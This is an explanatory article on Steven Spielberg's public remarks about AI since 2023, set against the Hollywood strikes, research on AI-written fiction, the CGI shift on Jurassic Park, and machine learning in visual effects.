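# Steven Spielberg on AI, Creativity and Society: His Public Remarks Since 2023

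## When has Spielberg spoken about AI, and what was happening in Hollywood?

Steven Spielberg is the American director of *Jaws*, *E.T. the Extra-Terrestrial*, *Jurassic Park* and *Schindler's List*. Since March 2023 he has talked about AI in a few interviews and one festival appearance. He objects to software replacing writers and other artists, says he has not used AI in his own films, and sees good uses for it in medicine and education.

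Few people in the film business have Spielberg's standing. He has made more than 35 features, according to the Associated Press report *Spielberg says he has the same enthusiasm* (Carucci, 2026). CultureMap Austin's *Legendary filmmaker Steven Spielberg to deliver SXSW keynote* (2026) credits him with three Academy Awards and with founding two companies, Amblin Entertainment and DreamWorks. The companies make him an employer of writers and actors as well as a director who works alongside them.

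Interviewers have a more specific reason to ask Spielberg about AI. In 2001 he directed *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, which he took over from Stanley Kubrick. It is about David, an android boy who wants to be human and to have a mother's love. The film came out two decades before ChatGPT, and its reputation has risen since. For its 25th anniversary, Spilde (2026) reinterpreted it as a film about the chatbot era in *Steven Spielberg's "A.I. Artificial Intelligence" foretold our solitude*. Spielberg himself mentions the film when AI comes up.

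### The remarks in order

Press coverage yields five main occasions.

- 2 March 2023, New York. Stephen Colbert interviewed Spielberg and the composer John Williams on the CBS talk show *The Late Show*. Spielberg was promoting *The Fabelmans*, a film based on his own childhood that then had seven Oscar nominations. TheWrap's *Steven Spielberg Tells Colbert He ‘Burst Into Tears’* called it his first appearance on late-night television. The exchange about AI came out as a bonus clip on the show's YouTube channel, as Sportskeeda reported, so it may have reached the public some days after the broadcast.
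- 26 June 2025, Los Angeles. Spielberg spoke to the news agency Reuters after Universal Studios named a theatre on its lot after him. TimesLIVE carried the interview.
- 13 March 2026, Austin, Texas. Sean Fennessey interviewed him on stage at the South by Southwest festival (SXSW), as a keynote and a live episode of Fennessey's film podcast *The Big Picture*. No Film School's *Steven Spielberg Gave a Filmmaking Masterclass at SXSW* is an account by people who were in the room.
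- 27 May 2026, online. Michelle Obama and her brother Craig Robinson had him as a guest on their video podcast *IMO*. Obama raised the subject of AI late in the conversation, according to TheWrap's *Steven Spielberg Says He Is ‘Withholding Judgment’ on AI*.
- June 2026, for British television. Rishi Davda of ITV News interviewed Spielberg together with the actor Josh O'Connor. The written version, Davda, in *Disclosure Day*, carries the date 9 June.

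Spielberg spoke about AI on three occasions in 2026, all while promoting *Disclosure Day*, his science-fiction thriller about the existence of aliens, which opened in Britain on 10 June and in the United States on 12 June. The Colbert interview promoted an earlier film, and the Reuters interview took place a week before the release of *Jurassic World: Rebirth*, on which he was an executive producer. The record therefore consists mostly of short answers given around film releases. He has not written an essay on AI or run a campaign about it, and it would be a mistake to read these answers as closely as a prepared statement.

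Spielberg has spoken about AI on fewer occasions than the number of headlines suggests. For instance, the Express Tribune's *Steven Spielberg denies Emily Blunt’s comments about AI in ‘Disclosure Day’* (2026) appeared on 17 June but seems to repeat what he had told ITV News the week before. Reports of the SXSW session also word the same sentence differently. Readers can check his wording against recordings of that session and *IMO*, and against the Colbert clip.

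Spielberg's first and second remarks on AI are more than two years apart. A brief search found none from 2024 or from July to December 2026, though it could easily have missed a passing comment. In November 2026 he talked to the Associated Press at a Museum of Modern Art gala in his honour, and Carucci quotes him on his enthusiasm for filmmaking and his choice of stories, but not on AI.

### What the software could do

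Generative AI is software trained on large collections of existing work to produce new text, images, sound or video on request. The usual tool for text is a language model. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a passage, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right fragment more likely. The finished model writes a scene one fragment at a time, with each fragment based on everything before it.

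AI-generated images mostly come from diffusion models. Engineers add random visual noise to captioned pictures and train the software to remove it. When a user supplies a description, the software starts from pure noise and cleans it up step by step into a picture that fits. Fortune (2023) described such models, somewhat loosely, as a kind of language model, and reported that visual effects artists were already using them to extend an image past its edges or transfer a style.

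Generating images with a diffusion model differs from computer-generated imagery (CGI), which Spielberg has used since the dinosaurs of *Jurassic Park* in 1993. With CGI, artists build a model of the dinosaur, animate it and light it. A diffusion model can supply all of that from a sentence, and the person who typed it may have decided very little of what appears on screen.

When Spielberg spoke with Colbert, ChatGPT had been public for three months. It could write a plausible scene or plot outline, but the free version could process only about 3,000 words at a time, while a feature screenplay has roughly 20,000, so it lost track of anything long. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger successor, twelve days after the broadcast. Image generators made striking stills but often botched hands, and text-to-video clips were crude and lasted a few seconds. Synthetic voices were more advanced, and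 Fox News's report on the Colbert remarks mentioned voice actors who were complaining about contracts that signed away the right to use their voices in generative AI.

By late 2026 most of those technical limits had gone. Language models could take in one or more full screenplays and rewrite them on request. Video generators produced realistic shots with matching speech and sound, and a short sample was enough to copy a voice. People still argued about whether the scripts were any good, but they had to take the tools seriously.

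In March 2026, the month of the SXSW keynote, Axios' *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement* (2026) reported that Netflix, Peacock and Prime Video were building AI into production and into what viewers see. Netflix had agreed to buy a company belonging to the actor Ben Affleck that uses AI in post-production. Peacock had introduced an AI avatar of the television host Andy Cohen to guide viewers around its catalogue. Amazon MGM Studios had an AI division with its own head. Directors were also taking positions on AI. In November, Welch's *David Fincher Details His Vision for AI Filmmaking* (2026) reported on how Fincher, the director of *The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth*, would use AI while keeping the work based on real people.

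News outlets disagreed about whether Spielberg was part of this shift. Axios listed him among prominent filmmakers who were softening their language about AI, while an Agence France-Presse story in The News (2026) about the same appearance described him as drawing a line in the sand. Both relied on much the same quotation, in which he accepted AI in some fields but rejected it as a replacement for creative people. The quotation better supports the Agence France-Presse reading. To show that he had softened, Axios would need an earlier, harsher statement from him about AI outside the arts, and his Colbert remarks were about art.

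### The strikes of 2023

On 2 May 2023, two months after the Colbert broadcast, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union of US film and television writers, went on strike. *The Late Show* stopped production that day and stayed off the air until October. Spielberg made his first remarks before the dispute brought AI to public attention as a labour issue, so he was not taking a side in a strike.

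The writers struck over pay, staffing and streaming royalties as well as AI. By June, *‘Spider-Verse’ producers scoff at the idea that AI will be creative* (Coyle, 2023) described AI as a top issue. Writers feared that a studio could have a chatbot produce a poor first draft, then hire a writer to fix it for the lower fee for a rewrite and a smaller share of the credit. The union asked for a ban on using AI to write or rewrite scripts, treating AI text as source material, and training AI on its members' scripts. The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which bargains for the studios, rejected the proposal and offered annual meetings about technology.

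The strike ended on 27 September after 148 days, and the union got most of what it had asked for on AI. Under the new contract, software cannot be an author, and nothing it produces counts as "literary material", the contract's term for the scripts and treatments that companies pay writers to create. AI text does not count as source material either, which can mean a lot of money for writers. A screenwriter who adapts a novel shares credit with the novelist and has weaker rights in the result. If a studio gives a writer ten pages from a chatbot and orders a screenplay, the writer has the same standing as someone who began with a blank page.

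The contract also requires a company to tell writers when material it gives them contains AI-generated text. A company cannot make writers use AI, but they may choose to if the company agrees and they follow its policies.

Studios can still generate scripts with AI under these terms, but they lose most of the savings if a union writer then works on the result. The writers did not get their ban on using their scripts to train AI. The contract only reserves the union's right to argue that such training breaks the contract or the law.

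The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, was on strike from 14 July to 9 November. For about ten weeks, writers and actors were on strike together for the first time since 1960. The actors worried more about the use of their bodies and voices than of their ideas. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, said the studios had proposed to scan background actors for one day's pay and use the scans forever. The studios denied this and said their proposal let them use a scan only in the production they had hired the actor for.

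Much of the settlement deals with digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a real performer's voice or likeness. A company that makes a replica with the actor's participation needs the actor's consent and must give a reasonably specific description of how it plans to use the replica. If the replica then performs in the same production, the company generally owes the actor pay for the days they would have worked in person. A company that makes a replica from old footage also needs consent, with exceptions for uses such as satire and docudrama, but the actor must negotiate their own pay because the contract sets no minimum. A studio cannot use replicas in crowd scenes to avoid hiring the required number of background actors on union terms.

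The contract has looser rules for synthetic performers, which are realistic human characters that software generates and that copy no identifiable actor. A studio that wants to use one in a role a human would have played must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain over payment. If the user types a real actor's name into the software and the character has that actor's recognisable eyes or nose, the studio needs the actor's permission. Some members, including the actor and director Justine Bateman, attacked the contract because it does not ban synthetic performers outright. About 78 per cent of voting members approved the deal, compared with 99 per cent for the writers' contract. In September 2025, a production company presented Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" for whom it said it was seeking an agent, and SAG-AFTRA condemned the idea.

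The Directors Guild of America settled without a strike in June 2023. Its contract states that AI is not a person and cannot take over members' duties, so Spielberg's own job had written protection against AI before the writers and actors won theirs.

No record has turned up of Spielberg discussing AI during the strikes or commenting on the AI terms of the agreements that ended them. His later remarks about writers' rooms overlap with the WGA's demands, but on the available evidence he made them well after the contract took effect, not in support of the strike.

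Spielberg's 2026 remarks came closer to Hollywood's contract deadlines. The writers' 2023 contract ran until 1 May 2026 and the actors' until 30 June, which opened the AI terms to renegotiation. He spoke at SXSW seven weeks before the writers' contract expired, and gave the *IMO* and ITV interviews between the two expiry dates. The release of *Disclosure Day* is enough to explain why he was giving interviews that spring, but his comments about who sits in a writers' room concerned an issue that unions and studios had recently fought over and had reason to take up again.

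## Why does Spielberg object to AI replacing writers and other artists?

Spielberg gives two reasons, often without separating them. He thinks art has to come from a person who wants to express something, and he does not believe software wants anything. He also worries about jobs, because he saw a new technology take skilled people's work on one of his own films. Either concern can apply without the other. A studio could replace a writer with a machine that writes badly, or keep the writer on the payroll while a machine does most of the writing.

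### A point of view and a soul

Colbert first asked Spielberg what he thought of AI-generated art. Spielberg said he loved it, but then described work "created not by a computer but by a human person" who uses digital tools to say something. He seems to have misheard the question as one about digital art in general, because in Sportskeeda's account Colbert then explained it again, adding that the technology was making graphic artists "very nervous". Spielberg said it made him very nervous too. Fox News instead took his first answer to mean that he loves AI-generated art as long as a person is using the tools.

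Spielberg was uneasy about people giving something they had made "autonomy" over their own point of view. He called the soul "unimaginable and ineffable" and said no algorithm could create it. Everyone has a soul, he said, and the thought of losing it because machines write the books, films and music "terrifies me".

"Point of view" is a natural phrase for a director, who largely decides where the camera stands and what the audience learns when. Spielberg thinks he makes those decisions more by intuition than by reasoning. According to No Film School, he said at SXSW that his intuition speaks to him in "whispers" that his brain keeps trying to drown out, and that he shot *Schindler's List* and *The Fabelmans* without storyboards. On *IMO*, TheWrap reported, he said, "You can't write anything until you have something to say." He was talking about his early years of writing scripts for practice,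 before Michelle Obama had brought up AI, but the remark supplies the premise missing from his Colbert answer, that art communicates something that matters to the person who made it. On this view, a computer cannot make art, however well it arranges words, because nothing matters to it.

When Obama did raise AI, he gave the argument a setting. Six writers sit at a table with one empty chair, "there's a computer at the empty chair and it's the seventh writer". He would not accept the substitution, he said, "because I don't really believe in sentience" and because nothing can stand in for the soul. (TheWrap's article introduces these remarks by saying that he "doesn't disagree" with AI standing in for writers. The quotations beneath that sentence show the opposite, so it is probably a slip.)

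By the phrase about sentience, Spielberg most plausibly meant that he does not believe in sentient machines. Sentience is the capacity to feel or have experiences, and a man who thinks everyone has a soul can hardly doubt that people feel things. Far Out's *Steven Spielberg reveals where he “draws the line” with AI* quotes his next words, that he does not think "that is an algorithm that is inventible". Willix, in *Steven Spielberg*, a Press Association report, adds that he called a computer which believes its feelings run deeper than ours "anathema" to his upbringing. People call something "anathema" when they reject it on principle, so he may also have meant that he would not want such a machine if someone built it. He can imagine one, since he described David, the android boy in *A.I.*, to Colbert as "the first iteration of a sentient being".

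### Could the machine still write a good script?

Even if Spielberg is right that software feels nothing, its scripts would not necessarily be bad. A plot can be coherent and a joke can be funny even if no one meant them, and a reader who enjoys a scene cannot check whether its author felt anything.

Spielberg has not said whether by "soul" he means a quality of the writing or a relation between a work and the person who made it. If it is a quality of the writing, readers should notice when it is missing, and researchers can test whether they do. If it is the relation, no reading test can confirm or refute his claim, but the claim then gives a studio no reason to expect a worse film. His word "ineffable" suggests that he would resist the question.

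The best test of the first version is in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). Twenty-eight writers from leading American creative writing programmes and three language models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of acclaimed authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages in pairs, without knowing which was which, and nobody judged their own work.

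When the researchers gave the models only instructions and examples, the trained writers preferred the human passages by roughly eight to one on quality. General readers leaned towards the AI passages. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT, training it further on the complete works of one author at a time. By the study's estimates, the trained writers now picked the AI passage for quality 58 per cent of the time, and general readers picked it 70 per cent of the time. Clichés seem to have been one reason the earlier passages were recognisable as AI writing. An automatic detector caught 97 per cent of the passages from the models given only prompts and 3 per cent of those from the fine-tuned one.

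This finding counts against the view that soul is visible in a paragraph of prose. It tells us less about films, because a 450-word passage does not have to sustain a character or resolve in the third act something set up in the first. The fine-tuned model also relied heavily on people, because researchers had trained it on everything a particular novelist had published and their prompts specified what the passage should contain. Spielberg could reply that the readers were responding to Han Kang's soul through the model's imitation of her.

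Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop*, studied writing closer to Spielberg's own work. They used professional scripts for short dramas, which are phone serials with dozens of very brief episodes, that had already been made into successful series on TikTok. They reduced each episode to an outline and had a language model write the episode from it. A second copy of the model compared the result with the original, and the system wrote rules for itself about what it had got wrong. It learned one technique that human writers use, which is to stop an episode in the middle of the action. On stories new to the system, the share of its episodes that ended this way rose from 34 to 67 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for the human writers.

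The five readers still mostly preferred the originals, choosing the human script in 47 of 75 comparisons and the AI script in 21. But the one professional screenwriter among them chose the AI script in 9 of 15. Five readers are far too few to support a firm conclusion. The study also doesn't test Spielberg's main point. Every outline came from a human script, so the model was filling in what a person already had to say.

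For a companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) interviewed 21 of the trained writers after telling them that they had sometimes preferred the machine's writing. Many said they could no longer trust themselves to tell good human writing from AI writing. Some changed their idea of what writing is for, putting less weight on the quality of the result and more on process and intention. Spielberg already held a similar view. The position is respectable, but people who adopt it after preferring a machine's work in a blind test have given up the claim that such work will be worse.

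### Whether audiences want a person behind the work

Spielberg could argue that people go to films and books for contact with another mind, and would feel cheated without it. Decent evidence supports this, at least for short pieces of writing. Justin Berg and two colleagues ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, giving people identical text and varying what they believed about its author. Participants rated it lower when they thought AI had written it or helped to write it, mainly because it struck them as less authentic. Nothing the researchers tried, including presenting the AI as more human and calling the work a collaboration, reliably removed the effect. But the average drop was only 6.2 per cent, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, and the experiments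 ended in June 2024, when fewer people were used to AI-written text.

A smaller, later experiment, Todasco and Cesare's *Know Your Author* (2026), did not find the penalty. In it, 254 people read a story of about 200 words with a human byline, an AI byline or none. The byline made no reliable difference to how creative or enjoyable they found the story, although they assumed that a human had spent far longer on it than an AI. A study of this size could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Berg's team reported, so the two results may not conflict.

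Both experiments told people, truthfully or not, who the author was. Audiences often have to guess, and according to the full title of *Beauty Is Human* (2026), when people love AI-generated art they "think a human made it". If so, Spielberg is right that people want a human maker, but falsely believing there is one may satisfy them just as well. His argument would then be a more direct case for telling audiences when AI has written something than for keeping AI out.

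His own example also raises a difficulty, because putting a computer in the seventh chair does not remove the points of view of the six people still at the table. In a television writers' room, one writer pitches a joke, another improves it and the head writer decides whether it stays, so the script was never one person's expression. Spielberg might answer that the writers would gradually start deferring to the computer, which is what he seems to have meant by autonomy. That is a real risk, but it depends on who has the last word, and the writers could keep it while still using the machine.

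Spielberg's remarks about the soul explain why he thinks a computer is a poor substitute for an artist, but his objection to the substitution owes at least as much to concern for the person who would otherwise have had the job. He told the SXSW audience that in his writers' room "all the seats are occupied" and that no chair has a laptop in front of it. RTÉ's *Steven Spielberg says AI cannot replace creativity* quotes him there as opposing AI "if it replaces a creative individual".

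### *Jurassic Park* and the "extinct" careers

Spielberg made his argument about jobs most directly in a June 2025 interview with Reuters, which appears at length in The Star's *No AI for 'A.I.' director* (2025). He had planned to have Phil Tippett create the dinosaurs of *Jurassic Park* with stop-motion, in which animators move a puppet slightly between frames. Then Dennis Muren, a visual effects artist at Industrial Light & Magic (ILM), proposed CGI. "That kind of made certain careers somewhat extinct," Spielberg said, adding that it had left him sensitive to "things that AI may do to take work away from people".

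Tippett recalls in befores & afters' *The oral history of the Dinosaur Input Device* (2020) that he was in the room when Muren showed Spielberg a computer-generated *Tyrannosaurus*. Spielberg immediately said this was how they would do it, and asked Tippett how he felt. "I feel extinct," Tippett said. Spielberg liked the line enough to put a version of it in the film.

Spielberg told Reuters the story as something he had seen first-hand, but he also made the decision to accept Muren's proposal. He can therefore speak with some authority about how quickly a director will drop a craft when something better comes along. He has not said that he regrets the decision, and regret would be surprising given how the film turned out.

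Two years before that interview, the writer Louis Anslow had used the same film to counter Spielberg's Colbert remarks. Anslow pointed out that computing had helped to make *Jurassic Park* and argued that artists need not fear AI. The producer Cary Woods (2026) has since made a similar case in *Hollywood’s AI debate risks forgetting great stories still matter*, listing sound, digital cameras and CGI as changes that expanded cinema without removing the need for creative vision.

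Anslow's point doesn't answer what Spielberg said about art. Spielberg had opened by praising people who express themselves with digital tools, and he already knew that his dinosaurs were made on a computer. The point works better against the general fear that new machines drive artists out, because film-makers plainly still needed artists. But an industry can keep needing artists while dropping particular ones. Spielberg had those particular artists in mind when he talked to Reuters, so the useful question is what happened to them.

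### What Tippett did next

Tippett told Below the Line that the decision did not surprise him, but "it was emotionally the end of my world". He came down with pneumonia and spent two weeks in bed thinking it was all over. His studio had spent months preparing for a stop-motion production, and most of that work was suddenly useless. Brian Knep, who wrote software at ILM, remembers Tippett's animators as "fighting for their lives".

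But Tippett's animators had spent years studying how animals move, experience that ILM lacked. Few computer animators at the time had made a convincing living creature, since most had worked on flying logos and cartoons. There was no time to teach Tippett's team computer animation, and some of them had barely held a mouse. So the two companies built the Dinosaur Input Device, a metal dinosaur skeleton with a sensor at every joint. When an animator posed it by hand, like a stop-motion puppet, a digital dinosaur on the screen took the same pose. Tippett's animators used it for shots in the *Tyrannosaurus* attack and the raptor kitchen scene.

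Even with the device, Randal Dutra, the senior animator, thought his work lost some of its life when technicians later smoothed the movements to remove anything that looked like old-fashioned stop-motion. He still became CG animation director on the sequel, for which he shared an Oscar nomination. Tippett stayed on *Jurassic Park* as dinosaur supervisor and won an Oscar for it, according to BAMPFA, the film archive in Berkeley. His studio then moved into digital work with *Starship Troopers*.

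The outcome strongly supports Anslow's argument. *Jurassic Park, Animation, and Scientific Visualization* argues that the joke about extinction exaggerates what CGI did to the stop-motion team, and Spielberg's "somewhat" allows for that. But these were some of the best people in their field, with a director who wanted to keep them and engineers who could help them move to CGI. A less celebrated puppet-maker would have had no such help, and most surviving accounts come from people who made the transition.

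Effects work also grew. *Phil Tippett Didn't Go Extinct and Neither Will You* (2025), a blog post about a talk by ILM's Rob Bredow, contrasts a couple of dozen effects specialists in the early days with hundreds of thousands of computer graphics artists now. The numbers are loose, but this growth is the strongest evidence on Anslow's side. It is less reassuring about AI, because CGI needed a great deal of labour and audiences kept wanting more effects, whereas companies sell generative AI largely on the promise that a few people can do such work in days. RTÉ reported that Artlist, which makes such tools, produced a Super Bowl advertisement in under five days for a fraction of the usual cost.

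That difference also helps Spielberg answer a question about consistency, since he opposes technology that replaces creative individuals but chose CGI over Tippett's puppets. He can reply that CGI replaced some artists with other artists, whereas a computer at the writers' table replaces an artist with nobody. This reply works only if he is right that the computer has no soul, so his argument about work depends on his argument about the soul more than it first appears.

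Tippett himself has drawn a different lesson. His studio now uses generative AI on a film called *Sentinel*, and in Cartoon Brew's *Phil Tippett On His Studio’s Use Of Generative AI* he calls it "a creative partner". The studio trains its software on photographs of its own handmade models. His animation supervisor, Tom Gibbons, likes the unexpected ideas it produces but says of its characters' performances, "It doesn't act." That is roughly Spielberg's complaint, though Gibbons uses the tool. Tippett also thinks that AI is arriving much faster than computer graphics did. He praised an AI-generated test of a moving robot, made without an animator, by saying that if an animator had sent it to him, "I would hire him."

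### Jobs in film and television

There is little good evidence on how many film and television jobs AI has removed. RTÉ reported that editors and visual effects artists fear it will hollow out whole categories of work. Joshua Davies of Artlist dismissed the idea that "no one works at the end of it", but he has a commercial interest because his company sells AI tools.

The most widely cited figures come from CVL Economics, a consultancy that surveyed 300 entertainment executives and managers in late 2023 for the Animation Guild and other artists' groups. Three-quarters said that generative AI had already helped to cut or merge jobs in their division. From the answers, the consultancy forecast that AI would eliminate, replace or consolidate about 118,500 American film, television and animation jobs by 2026, roughly a fifth of the total. The forecast was based on managers' expectations rather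 than recorded job losses, and was paid for by groups with a stake in the result. By contrast, Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite research by Erickson which found that, at firms using AI for creative work, it had changed people's roles without replacing the workers, and had made their contribution harder to see.

The financial incentive to replace people is easier to measure. Chakrabarty and colleagues put the median cost of fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words at $81, about 0.3 per cent of what their trained writers would charge for a manuscript of that length. The figure excludes the human labour of turning raw output into a readable book, and the writers' 2023 contract removes much of the saving on union productions. Even so, the gap is large enough that producers would find it hard to ignore.

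Employment totals will not easily show whether producers are replacing writers with AI. The Writers Guild counted 1,819 television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season, 42 per cent fewer than the season before. Most of the fall was probably due to the strike, which took up part of that season, and to streaming services ordering fewer series, rather than to AI. If a producer now leaves one of those jobs unfilled and the remaining writers use a chatbot to keep up, counts of jobs lost to AI are unlikely to include it.

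## Would Spielberg use AI in his own films?

Spielberg says he has never used AI in one of his films. He would accept it for some practical jobs and has said he might change his mind about others. Between June 2025 and May 2026, his answers became slightly more open to using it. In June 2026, newspapers quoted him as saying "I would never use AI", after Emily Blunt, the star of *Disclosure Day*, said he had offered to use it for her character's alien voice.

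### From "not quite yet" to the tool chest

Spielberg gave his strictest answer in a June 2025 interview with Reuters, which TimesLIVE carried. "I don't want AI making any creative decisions I can't make myself," he said. He surely meant all creative decisions, not only those he can't make himself, since he later said more simply that he did not want AI making any. He also ruled out using AI as a "non-human collaborator" to work out his creative thinking. That would exclude even asking a chatbot for ten ways to end a scene and rejecting all ten, because the director would still have used it as a collaborator.

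Spielberg told Reuters that he had not yet used AI on his films but was open to it behind the scenes, for instance in budgeting or planning. He did not want to use it "right now" in front of the camera, which presumably means in anything the audience sees, such as a generated actor or landscape. He called his position a line in the sand rather than in cement, because that left him "some wiggle room" to revise it.

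RTÉ quotes Spielberg as saying at SXSW in March 2026, "I've never used AI on any of my films yet." The "yet" fits what he had told Reuters, but it proves little by itself because people often add the word out of habit. The sentence does not appear in the website No Film School's account of the session.

The published quotations from SXSW add nothing to what Spielberg had told Reuters about using AI on a film, so his position on AI in his own productions had neither hardened nor softened. Agence France-Presse read the appearance as a firm line in the sand and Axios read it as a softening, but neither reading fits well. Nine months earlier, Spielberg had described his line in the sand as one he might move.

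He loosened his position in May, on *IMO*. Willix reports that he expected AI to "save us a lot of legwork" on tasks such as scouting locations. Software could narrow a scout's search for real places that match the script by going through maps and photographs first. Spielberg did not want AI telling him what a set should look like unless it was "simply a tool in a large tool chest" belonging to the production designer, who is responsible for the look of the sets. He opposed giving AI "the final word on anything creative".

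This rule is looser than the one he gave Reuters, because it only requires that a person make the final decision. A production designer could generate fifty versions of a spacecraft interior, pick one and alter the doors, and still meet it. The software in that example seems hard to distinguish from a non-human collaborator. Spielberg may think it matters that the designer, not he himself, is using the software, or he may never have compared the two statements.

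Spielberg is stricter about writing. He imagined a writers' room with a computer in the seventh chair, and he does not want it there even though the six people in the other chairs would keep it from having the final word. On *IMO* he also objected to AI telling him how to write a character's dialogue or where to put the camera. He seems to accept less AI in work closer to his own.

| Task | His position | Occasion |
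|---|---|---|
| Budgeting and planning | Open to it | Reuters, June 2025 |
| Scouting locations | Accepted | *IMO*, May 2026 |
| Designing sets | Accepted as one of the designer's tools | *IMO*, May 2026 |
| Working out his creative ideas | Refused | Reuters, June 2025 |
| A seat in the writers' room | Refused | SXSW, March 2026; *IMO*, May 2026 |
| Writing dialogue, placing the camera | Refused | *IMO*, May 2026 |
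| The alien voice in *Disclosure Day* | Refused | ITV News, June 2026 |
| Anything in front of the camera | Refused for now, left open for later | Reuters, June 2025 |

The tasks Spielberg would let AI do are also people's jobs. The Independent's *Steven Spielberg rejects Emily Blunt claim he suggested AI* (2026) points out that people usually do the location scouting, and people usually draw up budgets and shooting schedules too. Spielberg is concerned about jobs, but when he names work he would give to AI, he seems to consider only whether it is creative. Many location scouts would say their work is creative.

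### The alien voice in *Disclosure Day*

In the film, Blunt plays Margaret Fairchild, a television weather presenter in Kansas City who suddenly starts speaking an alien language during a live broadcast. This happens at the end of a single continuous take, which Blunt says lasts four minutes. The language is mostly clicks and strange breathing.

Blunt talked about this in late May on *Hot Ones*, an online show where guests answer questions while eating spicy chicken wings. According to an Independent story carried by Newswav, she said there were various ways to do it. "You could go the AI route, which I'm a bit terrified of," she said, adding that she had thought she could make some strange sounds herself. She did not say that Spielberg or anyone else had suggested AI.

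In early June, Blunt gave *Entertainment Tonight* a more pointed version, quoted in Westfield's *Emily Blunt Refused to Use AI in Spielberg’s ‘Disclosure Day’ Film* (2026). She recalled Spielberg telling her that "we could do it with AI, or you could do it". She replied that she felt confident she could "make some weird noises". *The Independent* later wrote that she had repeated this claim on *Hot Ones*, but the *Hot Ones* interview came first, and the quotations from it don't include the claim. The evidence for Spielberg's supposed offer is therefore the *Entertainment Tonight* remark.

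Spielberg told Davda in his ITV News interview that he would not have used AI even if Blunt had been unable to produce the sounds. "I would never have made that choice," he said. He would have gone "the old-fashioned way", by taking a recording of a dolphin or an elephant and slowing it down, speeding it up or playing it backwards. According to The Independent, he also told ITV that the film's sound designer, seven-time Oscar winner Gary Rydstrom, would have found a way.

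The quotations do not support the flat contradiction that headlines reported. Blunt described something Spielberg said to her, while Spielberg described what he would have chosen and, in the published quotations, did not deny having mentioned AI. He might have raised it as a theoretical alternative, or to take the pressure off an actor he had only just started working with. Blunt might also have made a vague conversation sound more definite to tell a better story on television. Neither has published a message or named a witness that would settle what was said.

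They agree that the sounds came from Blunt. She experimented alone in her bathroom and sent Spielberg versions including humming, Morse code patterns and what she called "weird Barry White sort of low singing" mixed with clicks. She then recorded in a sound booth with Spielberg and his sound designer. On *Jimmy Kimmel Live!* she called that her first day of working with Spielberg, according to Netflix Junkie's *Emily Blunt Surprised Steven Spielberg with Alien Voice For ‘Disclosure Day’*, a weaker source than the others. The team put one microphone at her mouth and another at her throat, and the sound designer then built the finished voice from the recordings.

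Spielberg's fallback plan was to use a slowed-down dolphin recording, which would have replaced Blunt's voice just as AI would have, so he was not insisting that a human make every sound. With the dolphin, Rydstrom would have chosen the recording and decided how to alter it, whereas a sound generator could have produced a finished sound from a description. For these few seconds of clicking, Spielberg drew the same distinction that separates CGI from a generated image.

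### How far does "never" go?

The Independent and The Express Tribune both quote Spielberg as saying "I would never use AI", the broadest sentence attributed to him, and credit the ITV interview. ITV's written report doesn't include that sentence. It also omits his remarks about Rydstrom and the phrase "by the way", both of which appear in The Independent, so The Independent's quotations probably come from the video. He most likely did say it, but anyone relying on the sentence should check the broadcast.

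Even if the wording is right, he probably meant only that he would never use AI for Blunt's sounds. His next sentence in both newspapers is about those sounds, so by "I would never use AI" he could easily have meant "for this". In the *IMO* episode, released less than two weeks before the ITV report, he had told film-makers to use AI "as a tool", and it would be strange if he had dropped that position without saying so. If he did mean all his work, he had withdrawn his approval of AI for location scouting and set design, and given up his "wiggle room".

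Spielberg had earlier told Reuters only that he did not want AI in front of the camera yet. In his ITV answer, he ruled out using it for an alien voice, which is part of a performance, even as a last resort.

### What counts as using AI?

Spielberg's statement that he has never used AI on his films is plausible if he means generative AI. It is much less certain if he means all machine learning, which includes generative AI and other software that learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Effects companies were using other kinds of machine learning long before ChatGPT.

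One well-known example is Thanos, the villain of *Avengers: Infinity War* (2018). According to VFX Voice, the effects company Digital Domain filmed markers on Josh Brolin's face with head-mounted cameras and processed the footage with machine learning. Brolin still gave the performance, and the software adapted his expressions to the character's much larger face.

Other uses of AI are less visible. Simulating cloth is slow because the software calculates how every part of it moves, so Digital Domain trained a system to imitate its simulator's results. The system runs at more than 150 frames per second, according to befores & afters (2023), which lets animators work with a full-resolution character instead of a rough stand-in. The company said the method was also useful for muscle and skin. Viewers wouldn't think of this as AI, and it isn't used to make decisions about the story.

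Digital Domain was also the lead effects company on *Disclosure Day*. According to its page on the film, nearly 400 of its artists delivered 418 shots, including the aliens, a range of forest animals and a train chase, and used a new system for simulating creatures' muscles. The company does not say whether any of this involved machine learning. Digital Domain's *Machine learning at the VFX studio level* says the company has built such methods into its work for years, so it would not be surprising if it used them on this film, but that is a guess. Spielberg himself might not know, because a director approves how a creature looks and has little reason to ask how the software calculated its muscles.

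*Indiana Jones and the Dial of Destiny* (2023), which Spielberg helped to make but did not direct, used some machine learning to make Harrison Ford look younger. The film opens in 1944, with Ford looking as he did in his mid-forties. ILM did this with tools called FaceSwap. Ford performed much of the action with tracking dots on his face, and ILM then replaced the face using old footage, digital painting, a computer-generated head and "even some machine learning", according to Lucasfilm's *Magic Show*. The old footage came from the first three Indiana Jones films, which Spielberg directed.

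Artists mixed the results shot by shot. Andrew Whitehurst, who supervised the effects, explained in *Turning Back Time for Indiana Jones and the Dial of Destiny* (Hogg, 2023) that they might take the eyes from one version and some of the skin tone from another. His colleague Robert Weaver called machine learning "yet another tool" and said it had not replaced the company's older techniques. Weaver's description is very close to the tool chest Spielberg described on *IMO*.

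*Indiana Jones and the Dial of Destiny* does not make his "never" false, because a director who says "my films" normally means the ones he directed. ILM's credits list James Mangold as director and Spielberg as an executive producer, a title that can involve a great deal of work or very little. But the example shows how much depends on the definition of AI. If Spielberg made the same opening scene today with the same tools, many newspapers would report that he had used AI, and he could reasonably say that it was visual effects.

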